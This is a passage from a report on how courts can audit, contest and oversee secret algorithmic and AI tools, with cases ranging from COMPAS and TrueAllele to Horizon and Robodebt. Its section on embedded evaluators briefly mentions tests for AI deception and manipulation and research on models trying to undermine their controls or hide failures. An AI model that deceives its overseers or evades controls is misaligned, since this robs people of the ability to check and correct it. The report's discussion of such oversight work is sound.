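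The paper recommends two further kinds of access. With a model's parameters, auditors can search for inputs that cause failures more efficiently than by trial and error, and can study what happens inside the model. With records from outside the model, such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, they can see where its problems probably come from. One objection is that this access would expose trade secrets. The paper responds that secure premises and legal duties of confidentiality can address this.

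Courts may well gain more from a vendor's records than from its tool's parameters. If the vendor has already found that the tool performs badly for defendants over sixty, the court needs the page of results showing this, and access to billions of parameters is a poor substitute.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur reached a more moderate conclusion in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider the ability to query a system the minimum for an audit, partly because it balances scrutiny against trade secrets and privacy. They think whether auditors need more access should depend on the claim they are testing. This seems right for courts. A court can test the claim that a tool ignores a defendant's address by changing the address, but it would need to see a vendor's records to test the claim that a model was trained only on lawfully obtained documents.

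Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even good tests of a finished model come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still developing a model and using it internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Outside tests may also miss failures that are very rare or deliberately hidden.

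Apollo is concerned mainly with companies losing control of their models, which is a very different problem from a faulty summary, but its point about procedures also applies to courts. A test of a legal research tool cannot show whether the vendor investigates complaints or whether its staff can read the questions a judge enters.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants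 s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their reports.

This differs considerably from the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an August report for METR under an agreement made before the announcement. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

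Even without a veto, secrecy can leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

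OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for its part of the programme:

- Its staff spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing some of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
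- They can use a handful of models and read the original reasoning texts, not just summaries.
- OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce or its staff.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that the company uses only internally.
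- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

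Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than it promised in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of employee-like access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that nobody can read the company's internal chat, and that employees are the people who tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

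### Could a court get the same access?

The announced arrangements are voluntary, and none includes a court. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms, and they agreed at a time of public alarm about their models. A trial court with a few dozen subscriptions would have little bargaining power. A national judiciary that buys for thousands of judges might have more success, especially if several vendors wanted the contract.

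The existing evaluations would not answer most of a court's questions. For example, a model that never deceives its developer may still omit a tenant's third defence. But the same method could help courts. A small expert team would work on the vendor's premises and publish its conclusions. Many courts could share one team because the product's design is the same everywhere, though each court would still have to test the product on local cases.

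For a risk score like COMPAS, the task would be much smaller. A statistician who signed a confidentiality agreement could probably read the formula in a day, find out whether it counts being male as a risk factor, and check that the software calculates what the manual describes. This would have answered a question the justices in *Loomis* asked repeatedly, but it would not have shown how often a high score is wrong in Wisconsin.

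Confidential inspection is also less suitable for courts than for companies. METR can tell the public that it reached a conclusion from evidence it isn't allowed to disclose. If a judge relied on such a report, the defendant would be unable to examine either the score or the evidence used to assess it. This raises the separate question of what the parties are entitled to see.

Courts would also have to decide how to choose and pay the inspectors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A court could avoid one conflict of interest by paying the inspector itself or having a public body do so, but few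 courts have a budget for it.

### India's rules for audits and contracts

A court can also write access into the contract when it buys a system. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations take this approach. Before approval, they require an assessment of the system's design and purpose, the source, quality and representativeness of its training data, and the risks of bias and hallucination in judicial work. The authority may, but need not, also order a trial in an isolated environment, whose outputs may not be used in a real case. The trial could include paired inputs and closed cases.

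Regulation 46 requires every contract with a private supplier to give the court's AI secretariat, its technical office, the right to inspect the system and its underlying data. The contract must also require the supplier to provide complete technical documentation of the architecture and training data, report incidents and cooperate with audits. The supplier may not use court data to train or modify models without written approval. Systems that handle sensitive data must run on the court's premises or in a sovereign cloud (infrastructure under national control).

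With these terms, a court could learn things that no outside test can establish, such as whether a translation tool's training data included enough text in a regional language. But the terms may be hard to obtain. Makers of the best-known language models keep their training data secret, and smaller companies build many legal products on these models without ever seeing the data, so they cannot provide documentation of it. If Indian courts strictly enforced the requirement for this documentation, they might have to do without most commercial language models.

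The terms forbid a supplier to modify a model with court data, but they do not clearly require it to give notice of other changes. The register of AI systems could record new versions, but only if the supplier reports them. If it does not, it could replace a model the week after an audit, and the court might rely on the old results for almost a year.

Regulation 38 requires an audit of every system at least once a year. The audits must take place "in-house", and nobody may share source code, algorithms or datasets with a private party for an audit outside the court's premises. The wording seems to allow an outside expert to work inside the building. Without one, the court would depend on its own secretariat, whose staff would be checking their own earlier judgments, since the secretariat would also supervise the trials before approval and certify some administrative tools as reliable.

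In-house audits keep case files under the court's control and give suppliers less reason to refuse inspection. But outsiders can find errors like the one in ProPublica's data when they are able to repeat the analysis. A court could keep the code secret and still publish the test method, the number of cases and the error rates for each group. The draft requires each High Court to publish an annual report that summarises audit outcomes, but the summary could be either a table of results or a sentence stating that every system passed.

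### Systems that courts build or run themselves

Brazil has gone furthest in building its own tools, and its greatest advantage may be its data. Ferrari and colleagues describe CODEX, the National Council of Justice's national database, which holds the full texts of more than 337 million proceedings. Brazilian courts already use it to develop AI and could also use it for testing. With that much data, even a difference between error rates of 20 and 22 percent would be easy to detect if someone had recorded which outputs were wrong. A database of judgments does not contain that information, so people would still have to check a sample by hand.

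Resolution 615 classifies courts' AI systems as low, medium or high risk and sets transparency and auditing requirements based on that risk. High-risk systems need regular reviews and documentation throughout their use. A court that owns its system can do this without negotiating with a vendor. It can keep an old version for comparison, record every change, and inspect a faulty system to find the cause.

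Owning a system does not make a court good at auditing it, however. Judges and technicians who spent two years on a drafting assistant have a reason to think well of it, and a court under pressure to clear its backlog has a reason not to look for faults. Outside researchers therefore need access to court-built tools as well as commercial ones. If a court keeps its system's test records secret, the system is still closed to everyone outside the court.

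Few courts can afford to train a large language model from scratch, but they can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, on their own computers. The model then doesn't change unless the court changes it, confidential files stay in the building, and staff can run 3,000 tests for little more than the cost of electricity and their own time. Experts can also study the parameters, as Casper and colleagues recommend, although their findings may not explain a particular answer.

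Developers usually keep their training data secret, although a few publish it, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. Without the data, a court can only question the model to find out whether it learned from outdated statutes or mainly from another country's law. The court also cannot tell whether the data included the judgments it uses for testing. The simplest remedy is to test the model on judgments issued after its release, which it cannot have learned from.

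## Challenge by the parties, appeal and responsibility

Courts have checks on AI that most other users lack. An opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, the judge must give reasons, and a higher court can change the result. In the six rulings with invented or misquoted cases, the losing side found the errors by looking up public sources. A defendant who wants to challenge a secret program has no public source to check and must first persuade a judge to make the vendor disclose the program.

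### Should trade secrets stay secret in criminal cases?

American law recognises several privileges, which allow people to withhold relevant evidence. The best known covers what clients tell their lawyers. Some courts give trade secrets similar protection. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that the trade secret privilege has no place in criminal cases.

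Wexler's argument against a trade secret privilege in criminal cases is partly historical. According to Pamela Samuelson's review in Jotwell, courts at first recognised no trade secret privilege, and the lawyers who drafted one in the twentieth century had civil cases in mind. The two sides in a civil case may be competitors, so disclosure can reveal a company's secrets to a rival. A criminal defendant is unlikely to be a competitor. No state had a trade secret privilege for criminal cases until California adopted one in 1991, and it was meant to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants. Wexler also considers the privilege unnecessary, because a judge can let the defence read the material under a protective order that forbids anyone to pass it on.

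Vendors reply that companies will invest less in forensic software if they have to reveal how it works. Mark Perlin, co-founder of the DNA analysis company Cybergenetics, told a New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. Wexler answers that judges can refuse abusive requests and that openness may encourage innovation. Written Description (2017) discusses an article by Natalie Ram, who likewise argues that such technology does not need trade secrecy to reach an efficient level of innovation. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* adds that secrecy can hide a poor product.

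The risk of a leak is real, but a protective order can exclude experts who work for competitors. Perlin also objected that his program has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. This argument is weaker, because an expert can run the code and search it for the relevant parts. A program that nobody outside the company could check in a reasonable time would also deserve less trust.

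### Two rulings on the same DNA program

Perlin's program, TrueAllele, analyses DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for traditional methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. Appeal courts in California and New Jersey disagreed about whether defendants may see its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote.

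Martell Chubbs faced trial for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. A laboratory matched him to DNA from the victim's body and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would have the same profile. The TrueAllele software then calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyer wanted the source code to find out why the two figures differed so much. The trial judge ordered disclosure under a protective order and, when prosecutors refused, excluded the TrueAllele results.

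In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed the code, and his side already had articles and manuals describing the method. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) object that many different programs, including faulty ones, can fit the same description.

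Another way to check the result was to run the laboratory data through other programs, which does not require the vendor's code. Slides by Cybergenetics compare nine methods on the Chubbs data. The simplest gave a ratio of 10,000, in line with the first laboratory's figure, while EuroForMix, a free program with public code, gave about 95 quadrillion. All nine pointed towards Chubbs, so the gap came mostly from how much of the data each method used. An independent rerun like this would not reveal a wrong assumption that all the programs share, such as the number of people in the mixture. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury weighed the figures.

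New Jersey took the opposite view. Police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd and later found a revolver and a ski mask along the route one of them had taken. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to both items. Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert read the code under video surveillance. He could take only handwritten notes, and a breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The expert replied that he couldn't test the code without being allowed to run it.

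In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled that Pickett could have TrueAllele's code under a reasonable protective order. A defendant must show a "particularized need", and judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the vendor, and any other relevant facts. The court was unimpressed by the studies supporting TrueAllele. As Cen and colleagues note, Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than all the studies the State cited.

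FST, a DNA program that New York City developed and used in thousands of prosecutions, also gave the court an example of what validation studies can miss. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the program's code, the expert who later worked for Pickett found that the code did not follow the method tested in FST's validation studies. *Pickett* is the more convincing ruling because it separates the method from the code meant to implement it. But reading the code is only part of the check, since even a correct program can rest on the wrong assumptions about a particular sample.

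Most courts have sided with the vendor. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which the defence sought TrueAllele's code, and judges declined to order disclosure in 21. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* describes a similar refusal for STRmix, a competing program. In 2022, New York's highest court reasoned in *Wakefield* that analysts set TrueAllele's parameters and review its results, so it was enough for the defence to question Perlin. One judge, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, quoted Perlin's testimony, "TrueAllele does the work, we don't." The majority had treated human review, which is meant to protect the defendant, as a reason to deny him access to the code.

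### Facial recognition and the candidate list

Source code reveals less about facial recognition programs because they learn from photographs which features to compare, and no programmer has written those rules down. Error rates and records of how the police ran the search may be more useful to a defendant than the code.

After a facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match" for an armed robber, his lawyer asked for 13 items, including the source code, the error rates, any edits to the surveillance image and the full list of candidates. The trial judge refused in May 2022, but in June 2023 an appeal panel ordered prosecutors to produce all 13. The New Jersey State Bar Foundation quotes the panel as saying that the defendant needs "the tools to impeach the State's case".

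Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that Arteaga had been in jail awaiting trial and that his alibi witness had died of COVID-19. He eventually accepted a plea deal, so the software's reliability was never argued before a jury. A right to disclosure helps defendants less if they have to stay in jail while lawyers argue about it.

New Jersey's Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that defendants should not automatically receive all 13 items. Prosecutors must identify the software and explain how the police used it, and the court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. To see the source code, a defendant must show a particularized need, as in *Pickett*. Miles's lawyer had admitted that he didn't know whether the code would help.

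The less secret material was already useful to Miles. The police had searched with a photograph from a suspect's Instagram profile, and one search ranked Miles only eighth out of ten candidates. His lawyer can ask why the police did not investigate the seven people above him. The ruling is sensible for an opaque program, because a jury can understand a question about a list of candidates but probably not one about the code.

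### Asking for evidence you haven't seen

Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in such disputes, in which a party must explain why it needs the evidence but often can't do so without seeing it. They call this the "privatization of proof", because the company that controls the evidence can withhold it while demanding a justification for access. Pickett succeeded partly because another court had already opened FST to examination, which gave his expert a concrete example of what might be wrong.

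The paper proposes a test for judges. A request fails at the outset if the party can prove its case with what it already has, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would reproduce the problem the party complains of:

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

Suppose a defendant says that a risk score penalises him for his address. The baseline might be permission to run altered copies of his file, which the judge rates at 6 for benefit and 2 for risk to the vendor, a ratio of 3. The full code and training data might rate 10 for benefit but 8 for risk. That ratio is only 1.25, so the request fails. A request for a list of the weights, rated 9 and 3, would pass because its ratio is also 3. The vendor may then offer a substitute if it is equally useful for proving the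 point and has at least as good a ratio.

This would move judges away from all-or-nothing decisions about source code. However, the numerical ratings bring back the Catch-22, because a judge who has not seen the code must estimate how much it would help the defendant.

A court can also stop using a tool and leave its trade secrets undisclosed. Houston's school district rated teachers with secret software called EVAAS and dismissed some of those with low scores. In 2017, a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He wrote that the remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", and the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores. This approach suits risk assessment particularly well because a court that cannot examine one tool can choose another with a public formula.

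### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives individuals a more direct claim. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the person might not understand it, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National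 law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

The word "actually" rules out explanations that are clear but false, like the one that hid the effect of a postcode. Someone still has to test whether an explanation is true, and the authority that sees the secret material may lack the expertise to do so. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this ruling concerned a private company rather than a court, and data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

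### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is a clear example of courts relying on software whose faults nobody had disclosed to them. The software, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent contractors, had to make up any shortfall it showed. The Post Office often prosecuted them over these shortfalls itself, which English law allows. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to Horizon.

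Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical and recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it believed most computer errors are obvious or due to wrong data entry. After Parliament repealed the rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, before the Post Office had to prove that it was working properly. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

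Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington and repeatedly reported shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007, the High Court ordered him to pay about £26,000, and legal costs of about £321,000 then bankrupted him. The judge gave detailed written reasons, including a finding that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Anyone could read and criticise those reasons, but showing that they were unsafe would have required the fault records.

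Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, had both a lawyer and a computer expert at her trial in 2010. Her expert suggested possible faults but lacked the records to investigate them properly, and judges refused to stop the case over the missing disclosure. That year, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that affected about 60 branches. They warned in a note that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

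Each subpostmaster saw the accounts of only one branch, where an error looked much like theft or carelessness. The pattern emerged when people compared cases. In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on seven subpostmasters with similar stories, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, began organising a campaign. In 2013, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office described software faults, and in the same month a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence. Until 2020, the Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people it had prosecuted.

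Bates and 554 others sued together, which let them pay for experts and demand Fujitsu's internal error records. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Appeals corrected the errors only after a civil case had produced the evidence that the criminal courts should have had.

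Bringing back the old rule might not help much, since a Fujitsu employee could have certified in good faith that Horizon was working. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists have proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known errors, audits and record of changes. The same disclosure would suit courts' AI tools, because a list of known failures reveals far less about a product's design than its source code does. In early 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, but it was still in force at the end of that year.

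### Proposed Rule 707

In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert witnesses when a party offers a machine's output without an expert. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

The rule would not have changed *Pickett*, where Perlin testified as an expert, and it would not give anyone a right to source code. But a party that could not prove a closed program reliable would be unable to use its output as evidence, which might persuade some vendors to open their products. The rule would not cover risk scores, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail and sentencing decisions. Public comment ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and officials may still shelve it along with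 the judiciary's other work on AI rules.

### The judge's own reasons

A judge who relies on a machine must still explain the decision to the parties. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply this justification because they produce correlations rather than reasons about the case.

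This argument is persuasive for risk scores, because a defendant cannot use facts about himself to answer the claim that people like him often reoffend. It is weaker for language models, which can write reasons that discuss the evidence in detail. The objection to those reasons must be that no judge has thought them through.

The Australian judge Michael Lee (2026), in *All the Right Notes*, comes closer to this objection. He distinguishes between gathering information, which machines can increasingly do, and deciding what matters and which values should prevail. Calling conduct dishonest or a response proportionate requires an evaluation that more information cannot settle. Lee would let machines take over work that needs no such judgment, but not decisions whose legitimacy depends on it. He also worries that lawyers have begun to think like machines by mistaking the volume of material for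 judgment.

An obvious reply is that nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either. In an experiment reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Similarly, a judge may disbelieve a witness because of their manner but sincerely write that the testimony was inconsistent. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet.

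Defenders of judicial reasons can accept this. The purpose of the reasons is to give the losing party something to contest, so they don't have to describe what happened in the judge's brain. If the judge writes that the testimony was inconsistent, the party can show from the transcript that it wasn't. Stated reasons also commit the judge, who will have to explain the difference if a similar case next month comes out the other way.

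But if that reply is right and it only matters that people can contest the reasons, a machine-written judgment with accurate facts and sound arguments is as good as a human one. The value of a human judge must then come from something else, probably the hearing. There, a party can try to change the judge's mind before the decision, and the judge can notice that an argument deserves more thought. A judge who signs a finished draft without reading it gives the parties reasons they can contest, but no such chance to influence the decision.

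Human and machine opacity also differ in scale. A judge's prejudice affects only that judge's cases, and an appeal goes to people who probably don't share it. A closed research tool may have the same slant in every court that uses it. If a trial judge and an appeal court each miss a certain kind of error 40 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16 percent of those errors. If they rely on the same misleading summary, the share missed by both could be close to 40 percent.

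### Influences that the reasons leave out

An appeal court reads the judgment and the record of the case, which might not mention that the judge used AI. Even a higher court that suspects AI use, as in *FJL v TGO*, may be unable to prove it. American courts generally don't allow parties to question judges about how they reached a decision, so a losing party can't ask whether the judge used AI.

An appeal court can correct many legal errors, such as applying the wrong limitation period, without knowing where they came from. The source matters more when the law leaves the judge a choice. Appeal courts usually accept a sentence within the permitted range if the reasons are adequate. If a risk score led the judge to impose a longer sentence but the reasons mention only the seriousness of the crime, the appeal court will find nothing to correct.

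Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook, which displays an applicant's information in a spreadsheet row and offers standard reasons for refusal. Cen and colleagues describe *Mehrara* (2024), in which an applicant argued that this format had constrained the officer's judgment. The department had deleted the spreadsheets, as it did every day, and the court did not order production of the officer's working notes. The court concluded that the technology had not restricted the officer's discretion.

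An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must let the applicant respond before refusing, but need not do so if the evidence is merely insufficient. A lawyer in these cases says that Chinook's standard wording has replaced expressions of doubt with statements that the evidence is insufficient. If she is right, the stated reasons could hide doubts that would have entitled the applicant to respond. In *Jahanian*, the court sent the application back for a new decision without determining what effect the software had.

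To review an AI system's influence on a judgment, a higher court needs a record, made at the time, of the system's version, the judge's question and the output. Access to the code can't replace that record, just as opening Chinook's code would not have recovered the deleted spreadsheet. Judges may object that such records expose their private deliberations, so a court could seal them and let only the appeal judges read them, when a party shows some reason for suspicion. A complete record would let the appeal court compare the output with the judgment, though it would not prove how much the output had swayed the judge.

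### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots in control, and they mishandled the aircraft. The subpostmasters were in a similar position because the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls reported by a system they could not inspect.

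A judge who reviews a closed system could become a moral crumple zone too. India's draft regulations make the responsible officer exclusively accountable and do not allow a black box as an excuse for a palpably wrong decision. There is a good case for this strictness, because judges who could blame the software would have less reason to check it, and litigants would have nobody to hold to account. A judge who knows that opacity is no defence may also refuse to use an opaque tool in a serious case, as the drafters probably want.

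Strict responsibility works only if checking can reveal the error. Suppose an output has probability *p* of being wrong, a check finds an existing error with probability *d*, and an undetected error costs the judge *s* on average in criticism or discipline. If the check itself costs *c*, a judge who thinks only of these costs will carry it out when:

p × d × s > c

For example, an AI output might have a 5 percent chance of containing an error (*p*), the penalty for missing it might equal 100 hours of work (*s*), and a check might take one hour (*c*). If the error is in a citation, the check might have a 90 percent chance of finding it (*d*). The check then saves 4.5 hours on average and is clearly worthwhile. For a hidden flaw in a risk score, *d* might be 2 percent, so the check saves only six minutes. Making the penalty ten times harsher would raise the saving to one hour, just enough to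 break even, but the judge would still miss 98 percent of the errors. Hidden errors also rarely come to light later, which reduces the expected penalty further.

Harsh penalties can even make decisions worse. If judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame, as Albright's bail study suggests, a harsher penalty gives them more reason to detain someone because of a doubtful score.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the errors they could have found. The judge would answer for an invented case, the court administration for buying a tool without testing it on local cases, and the vendor for concealing a known fault. The Supreme Court of India's draft does some of this. It defines a contracted "AI Service Provider" as remaining accountable for the system's performance, accuracy and fairness throughout its life, and it requires each court to document who is responsible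 for what. But it also places accountability for decisions "exclusively" on the officer. And if a judge uses a chatbot through a personal subscription, the company that provides it may have no contract with the court.

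## Human review in welfare, child protection, policing and medicine

Courts are not alone in relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Welfare agencies, child protection hotlines, police forces and hospitals do so too, with very different results. Five conditions explain much of the difference:

1. Independent information: the reviewer knows things about the case that did not come from the system.
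2. Prompt feedback: the reviewer, or someone supervising the work, soon finds out whether the decision was right.
3. Time: the reviewer has long enough to look at the case and not just at the output.
4. Real power to override: the reviewer can reject the output without facing a penalty or a rule that makes rejection pointless.
5. Prior testing: before anyone relies on the system, a person with access to it has measured its errors on the kind of cases it will handle.

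Only prior testing depends on access to the system, and the tester may only need to run cases through it. A reviewer can have the rest even if the vendor keeps everything secret.

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it chose which applications to check using a model that scored each one by its risk of inaccuracy. A civil servant then had to review the flagged applications by hand, but received no information about why a score was high (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021).

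Reviewers could read the application, but they couldn't tell whether a missing signature or the parent's nationality had raised the score. Amnesty International reports that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and that it learned from experience with no meaningful human oversight. A civil servant who knew that nationality had raised a score could have disregarded the score, but one who knew only that the model had flagged a family had a reason to keep looking until a mistake turned up. As with arrest records from a heavily policed district, the extra searching could teach the model to flag non-Dutch families even more.

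The reviewers' power was limited too. For years, the authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim a full year's benefit over small errors, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. An official who recognised an honest mistake could therefore still have to reclaim the full amount, even if this ruined the family. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

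Testing the model can reveal this kind of bias. Rotterdam used a similar system to score welfare recipients. After months of negotiations, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the machine learning model itself and ran an experiment showing that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

### Michigan and Australia: decisions without a reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for discrepancies in benefit claims and could make fraud findings by itself. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette 2018) reports that the software alone made 40,195 of the findings, and 85 percent of these were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong.

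The error rate was therefore about half as high when humans were involved, although the agency did not assign cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44 percent of the time is still terrible. Anyone who had checked 20 of the automatic findings against the claimants' records would have found about 17 wrong ones, without needing the source code.

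Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a check by officials. When a welfare recipient's reported income did not match their tax records, staff had often obtained payslips from the employer. From 2016, the government instead spread the person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and asked them to disprove any resulting debt. For example, a person might have earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and lived on benefits until June. The calculation gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they seemed to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits.

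The method soon became public and was easy to understand, since it only required dividing income by 26. It failed because nobody looked at the payslips. From 2017, some members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not contest those rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else. The government abandoned the method in late 2019 and promised in 2020 to repay A$721 million. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

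### Child protection in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The tool predicts how likely each child is to be the subject of another report and how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. It then shows the highest score for the family. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

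The tool's developers built it on records from 2010 to 2014. In live use, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so some families' scores were wrong, though most were close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but about 30 percent of the others. They also investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool placed in the top category, but 57 percent of those it placed there by mistake.

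The workers seem to have been able to do this because they had heard the call, because they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history, and because many had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons and did not display its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

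Workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong, since they would have produced the same pattern by ignoring the tool and relying on the call and the records. But they did not ignore it altogether. After the county introduced the tool, they investigated 71 percent of the reports that belonged in the top category, up from 58 percent. They probably treated the score as one piece of evidence among several. Their overrides limited the damage in individual cases but apparently did not reveal the fault that caused it.

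Later outcomes suggest that many of these overrides were right. When workers investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This evidence covers only the reports that workers chose to investigate. Except at the top of the scale, workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A court would have reason to worry about that difference, because a score that is too high can keep someone in custody.

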